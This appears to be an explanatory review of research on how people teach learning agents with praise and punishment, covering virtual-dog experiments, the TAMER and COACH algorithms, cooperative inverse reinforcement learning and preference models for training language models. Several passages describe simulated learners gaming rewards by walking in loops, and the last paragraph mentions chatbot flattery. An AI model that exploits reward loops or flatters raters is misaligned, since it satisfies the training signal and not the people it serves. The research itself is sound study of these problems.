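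In all three versions, people taught every kind of learner to stay on the path, but they were much more successful at teaching the action-signaling learners to complete the task. Reward-maximizing learners often walked back and forth collecting rewards and never went in. Model-based learners, which are better at finding the most rewarding plan, tended to be harder to train than model-free ones.

People did not cut the rewards that reward-maximizing learners were exploiting any more than they did for action-signaling learners. In Experiment 3a, they gave model-based learners slightly larger rewards for intermediate steps than model-free ones. In Experiment 3b, they gave the reward-maximizing learners slightly larger rewards for the later steps.

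Ho and colleagues used simulated teachers to show that the task was possible. Teachers who gave a large reward for entering the house from the path and moderate punishments for entering the garden or walking backward taught all six learners, including the action-signaling ones. Those who also rewarded each correct step succeeded mainly with the action-signaling learners. The researchers had chosen the learners' settings partly to make sure the learners could be taught, so the results show that a workable strategy existed, but not how easily a person could find it.

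### Other explanations for the loops

Ho and colleagues conclude that people have a strong bias toward using feedback as communication. But their models describe learners, not teachers. The experiments show that people's feedback suits a learner that treats it as communication better than one that treats it as reinforcement, and the researchers infer the teachers' intentions from this.

People's failure to remove the loops is good evidence that they weren't successfully designing incentives, but weaker evidence that they weren't trying to. Someone could give treats purely as incentives without foreseeing that the dog would walk backward to earn them again. Ho and colleagues point out that positive reward cycles are a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning, and we wouldn't infer from an engineer's mistake that the engineer meant to send the machine a message.

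The answers to the questions about dogs' preferences partly address this objection, since most people thought a dog would accept some scolding in exchange for enough praise. But participants answered these questions after the task, about short sequences that the researchers had laid out. A person can agree that a dog would like two scoldings and four praises without noticing that their own feedback lets the dog get that combination repeatedly. And the alternative in the questions was nothing, whereas the dog in the yard could go into the house and be rewarded for that.

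Experiment 3 provides a better answer, because people watched the loops happen. Participants in Experiment 2 judged a dog's ability well, with ratings that had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true accuracy. People in Experiment 3 could therefore probably tell that training was going badly, but they might not have known why. A dog that keeps turning around could be confused, forgetful or exploring, and a teacher who thinks it is confused might sensibly reward the right steps even more. Experiment 3b ruled out random exploration as the cause, but participants still weren't told what the dog's goal was.

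Alternatively, people may think of feedback as an incentive, but for a learner that barely looks ahead. A reward-maximizing dog that cares only about the next reward will act just like an action-signaling dog, since the best-rewarded step is also the one the teacher has marked as correct. Ho and colleagues take the preference answers as evidence that people expect dogs to care about later rewards. But liking a sequence as a whole differs from being willing to take a scolding to get the praise that follows. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020), Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, including Ho and Austerweil, addressed this possibility by having people train dogs that ran on either an action-signaling algorithm or Q-learning with various discount factors.

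Everyday experience may also give teachers little reason to worry about loops. The learners in these experiments cared only about feedback, but real dogs also get tired and want to go inside, so an owner could give badly designed incentives for years without seeing them fail. In the two-tile example, a reward-maximizing dog that lost about 0.12 points of comfort with every step would go straight into the house.

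The experiments also don't show how real children or dogs interpret feedback. Ho and colleagues reason that, because both are good at maximizing rewards, either people are very bad at teaching them or children and dogs treat feedback as communication. The researchers think the second is likely, partly because people succeeded in teaching the action-signaling learners. But those learners were programmed to treat feedback as communication, so that success can't establish that children or dogs do the same.

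A more direct test would be to tell teachers that the dog only wants the treats, and see whether they redesign their feedback. If they did, that would suggest they could design incentives but had been choosing to signal. If they couldn't, their original loops would be weaker evidence of what they meant. Ho and colleagues leave open whether people would teach purely by incentive in some settings.

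They also accept that people may use feedback both to signal and to reinforce. A biscuit is a natural way to say "correct" partly because dogs like biscuits. If feedback were an arbitrary code, people could just as well use shocks for right answers and treats for wrong ones, which seems very unlikely. The experiments therefore count against the view that people use feedback only as reinforcement, but people may still rely partly on its being pleasant.

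### How people interpret punishment

The 2019 article also describes research by the psychologist Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others on how students respond to praise and criticism. Students took praise well and criticism badly when they thought a teacher didn't know their ability, but this reversed when they thought the teacher did, presumably because praise from a teacher who knows a student's ability can suggest low expectations. A learner who only sought praise would not respond this way, and neither would the action-signaling learner, which considers only whether an action was correct. Ho and colleagues therefore suggest adding the teacher's beliefs about the learner's competence to the action-signaling model.

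In four experiments reported in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expected harmless punishments with a clear message to work as well as harmful ones, and in some situations preferred them. If punishment worked only as an incentive, removing the harm should make it less effective. People also readily worked out what a punishment was meant to communicate, and expected others to learn more from punishments whose message was easier to infer. These findings are about what people expect, though, and a harmless punishment might change behavior less than they think.

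Different punishments also seem to carry different messages. In *Undoing harm*, Mott and Solomon (2025) compared punishments meant to harm the wrongdoer with ones meant to undo the harmful act. People thought wrongdoers were more likely to improve after the second kind. When a wrongdoer was mistaken about which kind they had received, people based their predictions on the kind the wrongdoer believed it was, not the actual kind. This is hard to explain if people think of punishment only as something unpleasant, because the punishment was the same whatever the wrongdoer believed.

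What people learn from a punishment also depends on what they think of the punisher. In a study in MIT's *Learning from punishment*, people read about authorities punishing someone in a hypothetical society. Before and after learning of the punishment, they rated how wrong the act was and how selfish, biased and concerned with justice the authority was. How much their ratings changed depended on their prior beliefs about the act and the authority. The action-signaling learner assumes that its teacher knows the right policy and is trying to convey it, whereas a person who thinks an authority is biased may take a punishment as evidence about the authority instead.

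## What the findings imply for machines that learn from people

In 2017, Ho and colleagues argued that machines had learned badly from human trainers because designers treated people's feedback as reward to maximize. In 2019, Ho and colleagues called building machines that treat feedback as a signal promising, because it suits the way people already teach. They acknowledge that they did not test how people teach an agent they believe to be a robot or an AI. Their participants taught virtual dogs and a virtual boy, and someone who expects a dog to understand praise may expect less understanding from a robot vacuum cleaner.

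### Three ways to use feedback

The simplest approach is to give feedback to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm as reward. In 2001, Isbell and colleagues did this with Cobot, an agent that learned how to behave in an online chat room from its users' reactions. It had some success, but users gave less feedback over time. According to the 2017 article, this is a problem because people often stop rewarding an agent once it behaves well, and an agent that maximizes reward then unlearns the behavior. The other problem is positive reward cycles, in which the learner gains reward by repeatedly returning to the same state. A computer program can avoid them by giving rewards that cancel out whenever the learner returns to a state, but working these out in real time is too demanding for a human trainer.

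Bradley Knox and Peter Stone's remedy was to make the machine ignore distant rewards. Their system, TAMER, learns to predict how much reward the trainer will give for each action, and takes the action with the highest prediction. A dog that learned this way would gain nothing by stepping back just to step forward again. But according to the 2019 article, this also keeps the learner from generalizing usefully to later actions. Knowing that the house is rewarding wouldn't help the dog plan a route from an unfamiliar part of the yard, so its owner would have to give feedback on the steps there too.

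A second approach is to infer the policy the trainer wants, as the action-signaling learner does. Griffith and colleagues (2013) built such a system, as did Loftin and colleagues (2014), who included MacGlashan and Littman. Loftin's system can also estimate how often a trainer gives explicit rewards and punishments, so it can learn from silence. If a trainer punishes most mistakes but rarely praises anything, silence suggests the action was right. According to the 2019 article, people found these machines easier to teach.

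Both systems assume that the trainer's response to an action doesn't depend on how well the learner currently behaves. But an owner may praise a clumsy attempt because it is better than the last one, and the learner will take the praise as evidence that the clumsy version is correct. If the 2019 action-signaling learner started with even odds that an action was right and was praised for it twice, it would need more than two scoldings to consider the action more likely wrong than right.

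The third approach treats feedback as a judgment relative to the learner's current behavior. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, with Littman as the senior author, model this judgment with the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the value of state s if the learner follows its current policy, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a once and then returning to that policy. The advantage is how much better or worse the action is than what the learner would normally do.

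If the dog in the three-by-three yard behaves well everywhere except at the start, where it lies down and stays put, the start has a value of 0. Cutting through the garden is worth 4, so its advantage is +4 and the owner should praise the dog for it. Once the dog has learned to take the path, the start is worth 5.9. The same shortcut now has an advantage of −1.9, so the owner should scold the dog for taking it. The advantage of the first step up the path has fallen from 5.9 to 0, because the dog already takes that step every time.

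MacGlashan and colleagues argue that all of these patterns help trainers, who can give stronger feedback for larger improvements, stop rewarding what the learner has mastered, and accept an imperfect action until the learner can do better. The advantage offers another explanation for the shrinking rewards in the 2019 experiments, since a dog that already walks perfectly has no room to improve.

### Testing the advantage model

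MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people's feedback depends on the learner's behavior by having online participants train a virtual dog for three rounds. In the first two rounds, the dog was "bad" (it walked through the garden), "alright" (it avoided the garden but took a longer route than necessary) or "good" (it took the best route). In the third round, every dog took the "alright" route. The table shows people's feedback on the first step of that round, on a scale from −50 to 50.

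| Dog's earlier behavior | Mean | Median | Sign that the advantage predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | positive |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | zero |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | negative |

People tended to reward this step if it was an improvement and punish it if it wasn't, so their feedback depended on what the dog had done before. This counts against both systems that infer a fixed target policy. The advantage model doesn't fit perfectly either. A dog that always takes the "alright" route is doing no better or worse than usual, but people punished it anyway. They also didn't punish the "good" dog more severely for getting worse. People seem to have compared the dog partly with its own past and partly with the route they wanted.

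The paper then introduces an algorithm called COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. Its basic update is

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a)/π(s, a)

where θ stands for the adjustable settings of the policy, α for the learning rate, f for the feedback and π(s, a) for the probability of the action. The symbol ∇ marks the direction in which to change the settings to make the action more likely. Praise makes the action more likely and a scolding makes it less likely. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the fact that common actions get feedback more often. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, a component called the critic estimates how much better or worse things went than expected, and uses that estimate as f. In COACH, the trainer does the critic's job.

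If the feedback equals the advantage, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. People can give this feedback only if they can judge the learner's current policy by watching it act. In its basic form, COACH doesn't add up later rewards, so a dog scolded for stepping back becomes less likely to step back, even if treats follow.

MacGlashan and colleagues tried the COACH algorithm on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. People take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, so the algorithm applied each piece of feedback to what the robot was doing about 0.2 seconds earlier, and to a lesser extent to the steps before that. The trainer pressed buttons worth +1, +4 or −1 and taught five behaviors in under two minutes each. For one, the trainer first taught the robot to follow a pink ball, then used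 the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and rewarded the whole sequence with +4.

TAMER learned the three simpler behaviors but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts. It also tended to forget what it had learned. In one test, the trainer gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still near the ball and later gave a single reward for the same thing. TAMER treated the smaller total as a correction to its prediction, and the robot drove off. With COACH, any reward strengthens the behavior. However, the trainer was one of the paper's authors and used strategies that suit COACH, so the experiment shows that COACH can work on a real robot but not how well it would work with ordinary users.

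*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later adapted the algorithm to deep learning. Its feedback is limited to −1, 0 or 1, which gives the direction of a change but not its importance. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant which also credits earlier actions converges when the feedback equals the advantage.

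Littman and his coauthors explain most directly why this matters in the 2017 robot paper. They argue that people who aren't programmers need to be able to customize robots, and that expecting them to write programs seems bound to fail. Animal trainers have used simple positive and negative signals to teach dogs to guide blind people and detect explosives, so in principle people could teach robots the same way.

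### Should a machine assume that people are teaching it?

Demonstrations raise a similar problem, because a machine has to interpret a person's actions as either doing or showing.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the case for expecting people to teach. It describes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. In one example, the person makes two items, each a staple or a paperclip. The robot watches, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each.

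Suppose a person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. If they are only doing the task, they make two staples, worth 1.02. A literal robot learns that the person prefers staples, but not that the preference is tiny, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, they lose 0.02, but the robot concludes that they like both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore has a reason to show, rather than only do the task, even when the robot is literal.

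Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid, with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after ones that earned as much reward as possible. They conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach. Because the simulated robot was a literal observer, this is evidence that people should teach such a robot, but not that the robot should assume they are teaching. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) extends the same game to a robot that expects informative behavior.

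Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens if the robot is wrong about the person. They prove that a literal robot watching someone who is showing does at least as well as a pragmatic robot watching someone who is only doing. The proof compares three pairs:

- With a person who is showing, the pragmatic robot does at least as well as the literal one, because it is the best possible response to showing.
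- With a literal robot, a person who is showing does at least as well as one who is doing, because the point of showing is to improve what this robot learns.
- With a person who is doing, the literal robot does at least as well as the pragmatic one, because it is the best possible response to doing.

Mistaking showing for ordinary behavior is therefore never a worse mistake than the reverse. But a pragmatic robot, which assumes people are showing, is still best when they are, so the choice of robot depends on how many people show. Suppose the pragmatic assumption improves accuracy by 5 percentage points when people are showing and reduces it by 15 when they aren't. The assumption is then worth making only if more than three quarters of people are showing.

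Milli and Dragan also tested both robots on the colored-grid demonstrations from Ho and colleagues (2016), using that group's model of showing. As expected, the pragmatic robot did badly with people who were only doing the task. Even with people who were trying to teach, it did slightly worse than the literal robot, though the difference was not statistically significant.

One reason may be that not everyone in the showing group was showing. The showing model was the better fit for only 70% of that group, whereas the doing model was the better fit for 90% of the doing group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a showing group with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot was still more accurate in this simulation, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

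A model that predicts people's actions better does not always help a robot learn from them. Milli and Dragan found that a mixture of doing and showing predicted people's moves far better than either did alone, but the pragmatic robot was no more accurate when it used this mixture. They also prove that a model can get better at predicting actions while getting worse at inferring rewards. This can happen if its predictions improve for actions that already make the reward clear but worsen for ambiguous ones, where the robot most needs them to be accurate.

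The task also helped the literal robot, which, like the algorithm in the 2016 paper, could not mistake a safe colored tile for one that earns points. Without this restriction, showing might be worse for a literal robot than doing, in which case the second step of the proof would fail.

Still, the results agree with those for human observers, who learned much more from better demonstrations than from being told what the demonstrations were for. Milli and Dragan suggest that designers may do better to make robots that are easy to teach than robots that expect to be taught. Even telling users that the robot is learning from them could help, since people in the 2016 experiments gave more informative demonstrations when they knew they were teaching.

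### Language models trained on preferences

Developers also use human feedback to train language models, especially for tasks where software can't check the answer. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, in which developers first fit a reward model to people's choices between answers. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

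This combines both treatments of feedback. The first stage treats a choice as evidence about what people want, and the second maximizes the resulting score. The findings about dogs therefore don't carry over directly. A rater compares two whole answers rather than rewarding single steps, and a model that has finished its answer can't go back to collect the same reward again.

The first stage still raises the question of what feedback means, though. The usual assumption is that people prefer the option with more total reward, and choose more consistently when the difference is larger. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that people instead prefer the option with less regret, meaning the one that falls short of the best possible behavior by less. A step's regret is the negative of its advantage, measured against the best policy rather than the learner's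 current one.

Suppose a rater compares two one-step clips of the dog on the left side of the yard, one in which it steps forward along the path and one in which it steps back. Neither step earns a reward, so the usual model predicts a 50% chance of preferring either clip. Stepping forward has an advantage of 0 and stepping back has an advantage of about −1.2, so the regret model gives the forward step a 78% chance of being preferred. In the 2022 paper, the regret model fit a set of human preferences about a simulated delivery task, not language, better than the usual model did, and it led to better policies.

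Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, work out what happens if people judge by regret but developers assume they judge by reward. The machine then learns an estimate of the advantage instead of the reward. If the estimate is exact, this does no harm, because the best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less, so no loop of actions can earn a positive total.

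An inexact estimate of advantage can bring back positive reward cycles. Adding 1 to the score of every step doesn't change the predicted preferences between clips of equal length, so the comparisons can't rule out this error. The forward step would then score +1 and the backward step about −0.2. A dog that maximized this score and gave enough weight to future steps would walk back and forth forever. Knox and colleagues recommend taking the action with the highest estimated advantage instead, which avoids the problem.

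They argue that chatbot developers already do something close to this by accident. Although a conversation has many turns, developers commonly train the model to maximize the score of its next response and ignore later scores. That would be shortsighted if the score were a reward, but it is correct if the score is an advantage, which already takes the future into account. TAMER's shortsightedness makes sense for the same reason.

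The two models agree on many comparisons. Knox and colleagues show that this happens when both options start from the same point, run to the end and involve no chance. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions if the conversation stops there. The models can disagree about unfinished answers, single steps of reasoning and conversations that continue.

Kim and colleagues apply a version of regret to such cases. They argue that people judge an unfinished answer by imagining how it will continue, so their training method, RePO, accounts for the behavior of the model that wrote it. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, the larger of two small language models won 60.1% of comparisons after training with RePO. It won 44.5% with DPO, a common method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, and 63.9% with KTO, which builds on a different theory of how people judge outcomes.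 Because the preferences were synthetic, the results show that RePO can train models well but not that people judge by regret. KTO's similar success is another reason for caution, since two different theories of human judgment can both lead to good training methods.

Developers could also influence the raters instead of changing the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports three experiments on getting people to express preferences the way an algorithm assumes they do. This resembles Milli and Dragan's suggestion to help people teach.

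The reward and regret models both describe raters as judging answers, not as teaching. But a rater who knows that their choices will train a model might reject the better of two answers to discourage a bad habit, such as flattery. A reward model trained to treat this choice as a simple judgment would overestimate how much the rater minds flattery in that answer. The group's method suggests testing for this by asking some raters to choose the answer they would want to receive, asking others to choose in order to teach a model, and comparing their choices.
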